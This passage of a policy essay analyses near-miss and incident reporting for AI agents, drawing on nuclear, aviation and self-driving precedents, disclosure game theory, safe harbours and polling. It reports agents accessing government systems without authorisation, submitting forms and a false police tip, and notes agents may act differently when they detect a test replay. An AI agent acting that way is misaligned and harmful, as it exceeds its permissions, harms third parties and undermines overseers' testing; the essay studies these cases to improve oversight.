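One disaster can't show how often this happens, but the nuclear figures suggest that the problem is general, because 72 of the 74 precursors contributed only about a third of the risk. A plant could have halved its number of precursors without preventing either of the two that contributed the most risk.

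Developers could easily make the same mistake with AI agents. Anthropic's agents submitted visa applications on a public website without permission, and events like that may be far more common than break-ins. A developer could eliminate such events by blocking web forms and report a steep fall in incidents, without making it any harder for an agent to steal credentials or copy model weights.

The objection applies strongly to counting minor events, but much less to counting near misses that lie on a known path to disaster. The NRC assesses an event by which safeguards failed and what else would have had to fail before the core was damaged, so an undetected fault in two generators can score very highly, while a worker's minor cut scores nothing. If an authority selects AI near misses in the same way, its method doesn't depend on Heinrich's ratio being true.

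### When people take luck for safety

Another objection is that near misses contain useful information, but people may not draw the right conclusion from it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from events in which chance prevented a failure.

In one experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, participants judged the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only through luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the failed one. In a second experiment, students directed a simulated Mars rover day by day and earned payoffs based on its performance. Everyone received the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about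 earlier near misses. That group took more risks with the rover, although the extra information should have made them more careful.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. In decisions about hurricanes and about oil rigs in the path of a storm, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and made riskier decisions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. An article on PreventionWeb, a United Nations site about disaster risk, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, respectively. According to the article, people who have had different kinds of near miss will judge the same facts about a hazard differently, and nobody yet knows which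 view prevails when they decide as a group.

These results come from simulations and imagined scenarios, and many of the participants were not professionals who manage such risks. They also concern a narrower kind of event than most AI near misses. Tinsley and colleagues limited their definition to good outcomes that depended on chance, and left out last-minute rescues. When a tested safeguard stops an agent, developers can reasonably become somewhat more confident in it. In the example of the 10,000 runs, the 20 successful stops were evidence against a failure rate of one in five. It is a mistake to gain the same confidence when the agent gave up or the target happened to be offline.

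A report form can guard against this by requiring the developer to state what stopped the event, which safeguards had already failed, and what would probably have happened next. The same event could be accurately described as "The agent did not obtain any data" or as "the agent defeated two of three safeguards, and staff have never tested the third against this method". An engineer who reads only the first description has little reason to stop the test. INES, the nuclear severity scale, includes the second kind of information in its ratings.

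It is uncertain whether this bias affected OpenAI's decisions to continue testing after the warnings of June and July. The decisions look like those of people who had taken a risk without harm and concluded that it was safe. But OpenAI says the staff who made them lacked information that others had, and that lack would have misled even someone with perfect judgement.

### What carries over to AI

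ASRS depends on anonymity, which AI developers can't easily copy. An airline pilot who files a report is hard to pick out among many thousands, but only a few companies train frontier models, and a report that mentions an unusual evaluation or an unreleased system may identify its source even without a name. The nuclear programme is a closer match because the companies that report are few, large and known to the regulator. The NRC names the plant in every precursor it publishes, and its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page links to a public database of all precursors since the programme began.

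An ASRS-style channel could still work for individual employees, who are most likely to notice that an alert went unanswered. It would need an operator with no power to punish and a promise about penalties. Several AI proposals have borrowed from aviation's approach to penalties. Wei and Heim note that the FAA runs at least eight separate voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, so a channel for employees need not replace the company's duty to report.

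NASA's analysts work mainly from what people remember, but an AI developer has transcripts of what the agent did and can often restore the same starting conditions and run the agent again. It can repeat a blocked intrusion 1,000 times in an isolated copy of the environment, count how often the last safeguard holds, and estimate q from the results. The NRC has to rely on a model for q, because a nuclear operator can't keep repeating a power cut to see how often the second generator fails.

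The agent may behave differently in a replay if it can tell that the environment is a copy, and a test of one method of attack proves little about others. The logs can also be wrong, as METR found when it reviewed OpenAI's transcripts. An authority that accepted replay results would therefore want to know who ran the replays and to be able to repeat a sample of them.

A more serious difficulty is that models change quickly. The NRC can look for trends over ten years because reactors change slowly, and a generator that fails in 2024 is much like one that failed in 2015. A developer may replace its model within months. The new model might reach the last safeguard more often, less often, or in ways that the safeguard's designers never considered. The developer then has to measure both numbers in the formula again, and an old count of near misses is weak evidence about the new model.

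Nuclear risk models also rest on decades of equipment records and a fairly complete list of the ways a core can melt. No comparable list exists for AI agents. An authority could not credibly claim that an event had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, and a threshold based on such probabilities would make guesses look precise. It could instead ask developers for cruder facts they can document, such as how many safeguards failed and how the remaining one performed in a replay.

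Lessons about organisations should stay useful longer than lessons about models. When the NRC reviewed precursors in which a plant's own shortcomings had added substantially to the risk, the most common causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective programmes for correcting known problems. Several of the 2026 incidents had similar causes. Anthropic and its evaluation partner had a misunderstanding about whether test machines were connected to the internet, and OpenAI's teams did not put together what each had seen. Another developer could check its own tests for both faults, whatever model it is running.

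## Secrecy, liability and the incentive to report

People can learn from near misses only if developers report them, and developers have reasons not to. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, describe four. Competitors may exploit what a report reveals, the news may damage the developer's reputation, the report may expose it to lawsuits, and its rivals may avoid all these risks by staying silent.

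### What a report gives away

A report can expose five kinds of information, and each is useful to someone the developer might not want to have it.

| Information | Who needs it | Who else could use it |
|---|---|---|
| What an unreleased model can do | The authority, to judge the danger | Competitors and investors |
| How the developer trains and tests models | Developers whose tests may have the same fault | Competitors |
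| A weakness that nobody has fixed yet | The owner of the affected system or software | Attackers |
| The victim's identity | The authority, and people whose data the victim holds | Attackers looking for an easy target |
| What staff knew, and when | Investigators and the victim | Lawyers for anyone harmed later |

Secrecy about what staff knew mostly protects the developer, while secrecy about an unfixed weakness also protects the public, at least until someone fixes it.

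The reporting threshold affects how much a developer discloses and how much legal risk it takes on. Under a harm threshold, it files few reports, and much of their content may already be public because of the harm. But the legal risk is high because someone has suffered a loss they can sue over. Under a severity threshold, the report may include the developer's own estimate of how bad the event could have been, which could be used against it in court. A report under a pattern threshold proves that the developer knew about the earlier events.

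Near-miss reports reveal the most about unreleased models and safeguards, because these reports are more numerous and describe failures that outsiders never saw. A near miss harms nobody, so reporting one carries little immediate legal risk. But if a similar event later causes damage, the report could be used to show that the developer had a warning.

A developer can reduce its exposure by giving different readers different versions of an incident report. Services Australia needed to know which files OpenAI's agent had read and how it got in, but not how OpenAI had trained the model. Other developers could learn from the same incident without knowing the victim's name.

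### Why two firms might both stay silent

Suppose two developers have each had a near miss that the other could learn from. Each firm gains 2 from the other's report, because it can fix the same fault in its own systems. A firm loses 1 by reporting if both report, and 3 if it reports alone, because it then faces all the scrutiny.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −3, B gets 2 |
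| A stays silent | A gets 2, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B reports, A gets 1 by reporting and 2 by staying silent. If B stays silent, A loses 3 by reporting and loses nothing by staying silent. Silence is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, neither reports, although each would have gained 1 if both had.

A penalty can change the result. Let F be the expected penalty for silence, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance that the authority finds out and imposes it. A does better by reporting if:

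- 1 > 2 − F, so F > 1, when B reports;
- −3 > 0 − F, so F > 3, when B stays silent.

When the expected penalty F is between 1 and 3, each firm reports only if it is confident enough that the other will. If firm A thinks firm B will report with probability p, A will report only if F is above 3 − 2p, which is 2 at even odds. A regulator might therefore need its heaviest penalties at the start, before developers have seen one another comply.

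To compare this with real fines, suppose one unit is worth $10 million and the authority would catch one in five developers that stay silent. The fine must then exceed $50 million if the other firm reports and $150 million if it doesn't. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. New York's maximum is $3 million for a repeat violation.

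The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models much more, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same developer, 3% is $600 million. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily penalties, a report 60 days late might cost $60 million if a court treated the delay as one continuing violation.

Large fines work less well for near misses, because an authority is unlikely to discover a blocked attempt on its own. Even if a report cost the developer only $1 million, with a one-in-200 chance of detection the fine would have to exceed $200 million to deter silence about an event that hurt nobody. If inspectors sampled developers' logs and raised the chance to one in five, a fine just above $5 million would be enough.

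Developers have reported more in 2026 than this example would suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic both published incidents that no American reporting law clearly required them to disclose. One explanation is that outside researchers were already finding traces of AI agents, so the companies risked a more embarrassing story later if they stayed silent.

Companies may also have a reason to report because they deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose both firms have new near misses every year, and each stops reporting for good if the other does. Staying silent brings a firm a gain of 2 this year and nothing afterwards, while reporting brings 1 every year. Reporting is worthwhile if the firm values each year's gain at least half as much as the previous year's. But this works only if each firm can tell when the other has kept quiet. A firm might learn about a break-in at a well-known company, but it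 would probably never learn about a blocked attempt.

### The incentive not to look

If the duty to report starts when a developer discovers an incident, a developer that discovers none has no duty to report. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A duty to report incidents could likewise deter developers from searching old logs, and a lower threshold makes the problem worse.

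Suppose a developer spends $2 million reviewing six months of logs, and fixing the faults it finds is worth $5 million to the company. Each report costs it $500,000 in legal work and bad publicity. Under a harm threshold, the review has a one-in-ten chance of finding a reportable event. The expected cost of reporting is $50,000, so the developer can expect to gain $2.95 million. Under a near-miss threshold, the same review finds ten reportable events. The reports cost $5 million, and the developer loses $2 million on the review.

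These figures are invented, and no public evidence shows that a frontier developer has avoided a search for this reason. OpenAI searched billions of past runs and found the Medicare access. But it was probably under no legal duty to report what it found, so the case isn't evidence of how a developer would behave under a stricter rule.

The obvious remedy is to require developers to look for incidents. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. A law could also set how often developers must review their logs, and start the reporting period on the day a competent review should have found the event. Anthropic's model sent the false police tip on 18 July. With a review due on 1 August and 15 days to report, the deadline would have been 16 August, 52 days before Anthropic told the police. A court would still have to decide whether a competent reviewer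 would have noticed the event, which would be harder for one web form among so many actions than for a break-in.

Someone other than the developer could also look for incidents. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress, under which registered outside evaluators would regularly review each large developer and its models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. An evaluator doesn't face the consequences that a report has for the developer, but it may still hesitate to upset a client. Most near misses would also fall far below the draft's reporting threshold.

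Companies that signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September made a looser promise, to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). An independent committee is supposed to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether they have kept to the accord.

A monitoring law would also have to specify what developers must record and how long they must keep it. Otherwise, a developer could delete embarrassing entries from its logs before reviewing them on schedule.

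### The industry's case for voluntary channels

Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) argues against including near misses in a broad reporting mandate. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It wants formal reports for incidents that meet a precise definition, and considers voluntary channels "generally better suited" to near misses and other early warnings.

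The Forum argues that broad definitions could bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. It also argues that short deadlines could produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the root cause by then. Finally, it argues that a company will share less with a sharing group if what it contributes can trigger a formal duty to report.

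The last argument is the most persuasive, because it follows from the same incentives as the two-firm example. The other two are mainly arguments for careful drafting. A rule can exclude ordinary refused requests and require a short notice first and an account of the causes later.

The Forum's members signed their own information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum credits the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge how well it works.

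The agreement also leaves out many of those who need a warning. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble in May and June 2026, while the agreement was in force. Even if OpenAI had shared these signs with the other members, Hugging Face would not have received the warning through this channel because it isn't a member. The Forum may be right about how to encourage candour, but its members are the companies that would have to comply with a mandate.

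### SAFE, a proposed exchange for agent incidents

On 4 August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened a wider scheme for public comment. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect reports of incidents and near misses in confidence, notify affected organisations and look for recurring failures. It could then publish guidance, tests and detection rules for everyone. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft as members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations.

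The proposal is partly a fixed list of events. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that members would have to disclose three kinds of event, along with certain near misses:

- an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- it breaches confidential information;
- it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

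Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company that believed its test was a simulation would still have to report. This would settle the doubt about how to classify Anthropic's three breaches under the federal guidance.

SAFE also sets a different deadline for each audience. A member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send the exchange a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. If the four business days had run from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had documented the Medicare access, the confidential report would have been due on 18 August. Under SAFE, Services Australia should have heard at about the same time or earlier, but OpenAI emailed it on 10 September.

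Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because companies don't publish an agent's failed attempts. But members would have to volunteer this information. OpenAI and Anthropic were the two developers with the most to contribute, and Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that neither belonged to the alliance.

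Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared the records SAFE would require to an aircraft's flight recorder. Members would preserve an agent's prompts, actions and permissions so that experts could reconstruct what happened. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* points out that SAFE has no safe harbour, meaning no rule that protects prompt, honest reporters from some penalties or from having the report used against them. The draft leaves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties intact, so a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the same records in a lawsuit.

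The objection that logs create evidence against the company keeping them is stronger against voluntary record-keeping than against a legal duty. If keeping logs is optional, the most careful company creates the most such evidence. A law that makes every developer keep the same records removes that disadvantage.

### Different details for different readers

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a third arrangement. Under their scheme, developers would give government bodies the most information, including details of how they develop and deploy models. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards, but no commercially sensitive details of development. Developers could therefore report what a model did without disclosing its architecture, training methods or data.

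The line between these tiers can be hard to draw. A new method for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it may also improve the product. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and do not offer a precise test. They also say that government recipients need secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence. Reporting to an office that can't keep the information secret or understand it could do more harm than good.

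Developers would receive other companies' information only if they contributed their own. In the two-firm example, a silent firm would no longer gain 2 from its rival's report. If B reports, A now gets 1 by reporting and 0 by staying silent, so A reports even without a fine. But A still loses 3 by reporting if B stays silent. Without a fine, A should therefore report only if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to report.

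Kolt and colleagues suggest another incentive: developers could pay a deposit and get it back gradually while they took part in good faith. If a firm expected to lose 3 or more of its deposit by staying silent, it would have no reason to wait for the others to report. Someone would still have to check for good faith, since a company could file a few trivial reports to keep its access and hide the serious ones.

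| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE draft | Kolt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Six large companies | Developers, users of AI systems, cloud providers, researchers and others that join | Frontier developers |
| Near misses | Voluntary sharing | Members report certain kinds | Part of the information on risks and harms |
| Main recipients | Other members | The exchange and affected organisations | Government, with less detail for contributing developers and experts |
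| Public account | No routine publication | Preliminary facts within 30 days, where appropriate | No routine publication |
| Legal protection | Limits on how members use the information | No safe harbour | A safe harbour, if governments build the scheme into law |

SAFE has the clearest triggers and the best provision for victims. Kolt and colleagues deal better with secrecy and with companies that take information without giving any. A law could use SAFE's deadlines and list of events, and send different parts of each report to different readers, as Kolt and colleagues propose.

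### Confidential reports and anonymous summaries

Confidentiality protects a report from competitors and attackers more reliably than from other parts of government. California's confidentiality rule still lets officials share reports with the legislature and federal agencies. Congress may ask for such records too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming Democratic committee leaders who have promised to investigate AI companies, among other targets. A developer that files a confidential report therefore can't be sure who will later read it.

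Anonymous summaries let the public see trends without naming companies, but in such a small industry readers may still recognise the source. Kolt and colleagues propose removing names from the versions that other companies and experts see, but keeping them in the government's version.

Published totals can also reveal how many incidents a single company reported. If only two developers report, each can subtract its own number from the total to learn the other's. An authority can avoid this by publishing a category's total only when several companies have contributed to it, or by merging small categories. Broader categories reveal less about each company but are less useful to an engineer looking for a particular fault.

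### Safe harbours and the courts

A safe harbour reduces the cost of reporting. If it halved both costs in the two-firm example, the expected penalties needed to induce reporting would also halve, to 0.5 and 1.5. A safe harbour alone would not lead firms to report, because each would still receive its rival's report whether or not it filed its own. A waiver appeals only to a company that fears a penalty. Pilots who report to NASA can avoid a fine or suspension, but California's maximum fine is so low that a large AI developer would gain much less from a waiver.

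The White House has tried both threats and leniency. When the Super Intelligence Force demanded disclosure in October, it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In November, the Force's officials urged federal agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official. The officials feared that existing enforcement standards discouraged companies from sharing important information.

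Legal protection encourages companies to report incidents if agencies offer it only to those that report promptly, because silence then becomes riskier by comparison. If agencies protect everyone, a silent company benefits just as much as a candid one. Federal agencies also can't promise protection from state prosecutors or private lawsuits. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers.

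Developers already have some protection in court. If a company's lawyers direct an investigation, attorney-client privilege may keep their communications with staff confidential. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, or logs that the company keeps anyway. In most American courts, a company that gives privileged findings to the government loses the privilege, so its lawyers have a reason to recommend a short, uninformative report.

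Congress addressed this problem in its 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. The law bars anyone from using a required report, or documents the company created solely to prepare it, as evidence in a lawsuit. Claimants can still seek the original logs and emails. A similar rule for AI would let engineers write frankly about causes without hiding the facts from claimants.

Critics object that safe harbours protect negligent companies. Suppose a developer reports that its agents have taken over an internal system, but lets the test continue. Six days later, the agents break into a hospital and shut down its appointment system. If the report gave the developer full immunity, the hospital would have to bear its own losses. But without any protection, the developer's lawyers might have advised against a candid report, and the authority would have lost its chance to intervene.

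Protecting only the report avoids both results. The hospital couldn't show the report to a jury, but it could use the logs, internal messages and staff testimony to prove that the developer knew about the danger and carried on. The hospital would also need to know whose agents were responsible, so the report should be protected only if the developer notifies its victims. A developer that filed late, hid facts or repeated the same test without fixing the fault should lose any waiver of fines as well.

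The objection to safe harbours is weaker when the reportable event is a near miss, because nobody has a loss to recover. Waiving fines for a promptly reported near miss takes nothing from a victim, but waiving them after a death could remove an important penalty for carelessness. Safe harbours therefore suit a near-miss threshold better than a harm threshold.

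## What disclosure does to public trust

Developers keep incidents quiet partly because they fear for their reputations. Publishing an incident can change what people think of the company, of the authority that supervises it and of AI in general, and it can improve one of these opinions while damaging another. Someone who read about the Medicare access might conclude that OpenAI was careless but honest, that the Australian government's monitoring was poor, and that AI agents are more dangerous than they had seemed. The evidence on each kind of trust is uneven, and very little of it concerns near misses.

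### Anger at the event and anger at late notice

The Philadelphia police objected both to the false tip and to how late they heard about it. In statements quoted by TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*, they wrote that unsolved cases involve "grieving families" and that technology companies must prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. Those complaints would have applied even if Anthropic had reported the tip the next day. The police also called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of that delay came before Anthropic had found the tip.

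The tip did almost no practical harm, but officials took it seriously. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reported that the police department published its account ahead of Anthropic's report, citing "full government transparency and accountability". FOX 29's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* reported that the department was also working with the city's law department. The White House also responded to Anthropic's report by demanding immediate disclosure.

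In Australia, the delay drew more of the criticism. Prime Minister Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by it. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. She may have meant the access, the late notice or both. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began by apologising and said the company had work to do "to rebuild trust with the Australian people", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

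Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and because its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. He told the committee that the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, the week before, OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. The two cases would make a useful comparison because they involve the same company and country but very different delays, though no known survey asked Australians about both.

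Kwon also agreed that the Medicare access might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI had therefore disclosed something it could probably have hidden, and it faced a public inquiry partly because the disclosure was late. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to stay silent. But OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting, and Kwon said it would set "clear expectations". A developer that meets a legal deadline can show that it did not report late, which gives its reputation some protection.

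### What the polls measured

No poll found so far isolates the effect of a disclosure. The closest is a question that Reuters/Ipsos has repeated since March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in the poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share so far. The September poll surveyed 1,277 adults, and if the August sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. Both polls also came after the July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and between them an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the risk of human extinction.

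Answers to another repeated question moved the other way. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably on 1–5 October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. News of the Medicare access broke on 24 September. Either the news had little effect on American opinion or something else outweighed it.

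Results from different polls are hard to combine. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 11% chose the positive answer, and half were unsure or didn't answer. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in the answer options. Some polls also measure different opinions. AP-NORC found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), but people can hold that view whether or not they trust the companies.

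Trust in the companies was low in every survey that touched on it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that people tended not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly on their own. Tsipursky's *AI near misses* cites a figure from Australia's privacy regulator that only 4% of people there trust AI companies to use personal information responsibly, which leaves little room for trust to fall.

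Most Americans polled by Reuters/Ipsos said federal officials should play a major role in setting safety standards. But Navigator Research found that a majority disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and that many trusted neither party on the issue or weren't sure which to trust. A confidential report to a federal office may reassure few people if they doubt the office.

A JWS Research survey in August, before the Medicare case became public, found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, while 28% were conflicted. There is no known follow-up survey. Repeating the question would show whether opinion of AI had changed, but would not measure opinion of OpenAI or the government.

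### Telling people before someone else does

Better evidence comes from courtrooms and hospitals. Lawyers "steal thunder" when they reveal damaging facts about their own side before the opponent can. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) reports two experiments on this tactic, one using a criminal trial with 257 students and the other a civil trial with 148. Each student in the first experiment received one of three versions of the trial: the damaging information about the defendant was absent, came from the prosecutor alone, or came from the defence first and then from the prosecutor. In both experiments, the information did less damage when the side it hurt raised it first, apparently because that side seemed more credible.

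Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) tested the same idea on an organisation in a crisis. Participants rated the organisation as more credible when it broke the news itself than when someone else did. Those who found it more credible also tended to see the crisis as less severe.

These experiments compare self-disclosure with exposure by somebody else, but it is also possible that nobody finds out about an incident. Suppose that disclosing an incident does half as much damage to a company's reputation as being caught. The company then gains by disclosing only if the chance of exposure is above 50%. Few blocked attempts would be that likely to be exposed, so concern for reputation is a reason to publish incidents that outsiders could discover, but only a weak reason to publish near misses.

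Mazor and colleagues (2004), in *Health Plan Members' Views about Disclosure of Medical Errors*, surveyed 958 members of a New England health plan about invented cases in which a doctor either did or didn't fully admit a mistake to the patient. Members said they would trust the doctor more, and would be less likely to change doctors, after a full admission. A full admission reduced their interest in legal advice for only one of the two kinds of error in the cases.

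The University of Michigan's hospitals went further and combined disclosure with offers of compensation. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that after the programme began, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no control group, so other changes in Michigan may explain part of the fall, and the compensation may have mattered more than the disclosure. A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals, which did use comparison hospitals, found that the rate of new claims improved at some and that liability trends worsened at none.

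The hospital results are relevant to Services Australia and the Philadelphia police, who were in roughly the position of the patient. The results support telling the victim early and fully, but they offer much less support for publishing the incident, because a doctor who admits an error to a patient doesn't also make it public.

No comparable experiment on AI developers is known. Researchers could run a fairly simple one by describing the same blocked intrusion to people as a notice the developer issued promptly, a notice it issued three months late, an announcement by the target, or one incident in a yearly total. They would then ask separately how much people trust the company, the regulator and AI.

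### Twelve years of counting disengagements

California has already tried publishing near misses by company. Under rules from 2014, companies testing self-driving cars had to report each year how often the technology "disengaged". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or safe operation required it. Most disengagements harmed nobody, so they were a kind of near miss.

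Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* lists the figures for three companies in the year to November 2025.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

By raw disengagement counts, Waymo looks almost as bad as Nuro, although it drove 21 times as far. Per mile, though, Zoox looks three times as safe as Waymo. Chance can't explain that gap, because at Zoox's rate Waymo would have had only about 55 disengagements. Zoox may have had better technology, easier roads or a different standard for what to report.

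The figures also covered different shares of each company's driving, because companies didn't have to report disengagements in their commercial services. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so most of its driving fell outside the reports. The California Department of Motor Vehicles warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, still used them to compare companies, as journalists had for years.

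The definition of a disengagement was a problem from early on. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) criticized differences in what teams reported, and The Robot Report noted criticism that the wording let companies leave some events out. The California DMV itself described the rule in two ways. In an early note quoted in WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*, it said the definition was meant to keep manufacturers from reporting "each common or routine disengagement", but its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says the old rule required companies to report any deactivation, including routine ones.

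A company that told its drivers to take over at the first doubt would have reported more disengagements than one that let the car continue, so the measure could make a cautious company look worse. Waymo and Cruise both rejected it in 2020, even though Cruise's own miles per disengagement had risen 134% the year before, as Claims Journal (2020) reported. Three years later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV revoked the company's permit after claims that it had paused the video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise's improving disengagement figures had not shown how candid the company would be after a serious accident.

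The rule no longer exists. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced its replacement on 28 April, with some provisions phased in over the following months. The DMV dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report system failures, cars that get stuck in traffic, hard braking during tests, crashes and total miles. Hard braking means that the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. Two companies with the same sensor data should therefore count the same number of hard-braking events, though they could still disagree about what counts as a system failure.

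The new mileage rule fills a gap that remains in federal rules. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that those rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage but the other companies don't, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

Twelve years of public reports did not make Californians trust self-driving cars. The State Assembly's paper cites a UC Berkeley survey in which 51% of pedestrians and cyclists in San Francisco trusted them, as did 47% of other drivers and 72.5% of passengers. Trust might have been lower without the reports. In a national poll by a road safety group, 61% said making companies meet minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns, which suggests many people want someone to set and enforce a standard.

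### The developer that checks more

AI incident counts have the same weakness, and they can also miss incidents the developer hasn't noticed. Unlike a test driver, who usually knows when he has taken the wheel, a developer may not know what its agents did until someone reads the logs.

Suppose two developers each carry out 100 million runs, and in both cases one run in 100,000 includes an unauthorised action. Developer A checks ten times as many runs as developer B. Both choose the runs at random, and their reviewers miss nothing.

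| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs carried out | 100 million | 100 million |
| Runs checked | 10 million | 1 million |
| Events found and published | 100 | 10 |
| Events per million runs carried out | 1 | 0.1 |
| Events per million runs checked | 10 | 10 |
| Events still undiscovered | 900 | 990 |

The agents are equally safe, but A publishes ten times as many events. If A then halves its true rate, it will find about 50 and still look five times as dangerous as B. Dividing by all runs carried out, the closest equivalent of miles driven, doesn't correct for this. Only dividing by the number of runs checked makes the two comparable, and even that fails if B checks only runs that set off an alarm, because those are more likely to contain a problem.

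A regulator could ask every developer to review a random sample of the same size in the same way, but the counts would still vary by chance. A developer with a true rate of ten events per million would usually find between 4 and 17 in a sample of one million, so a league table that ranked a company with 8 above one with 13 would mean very little.

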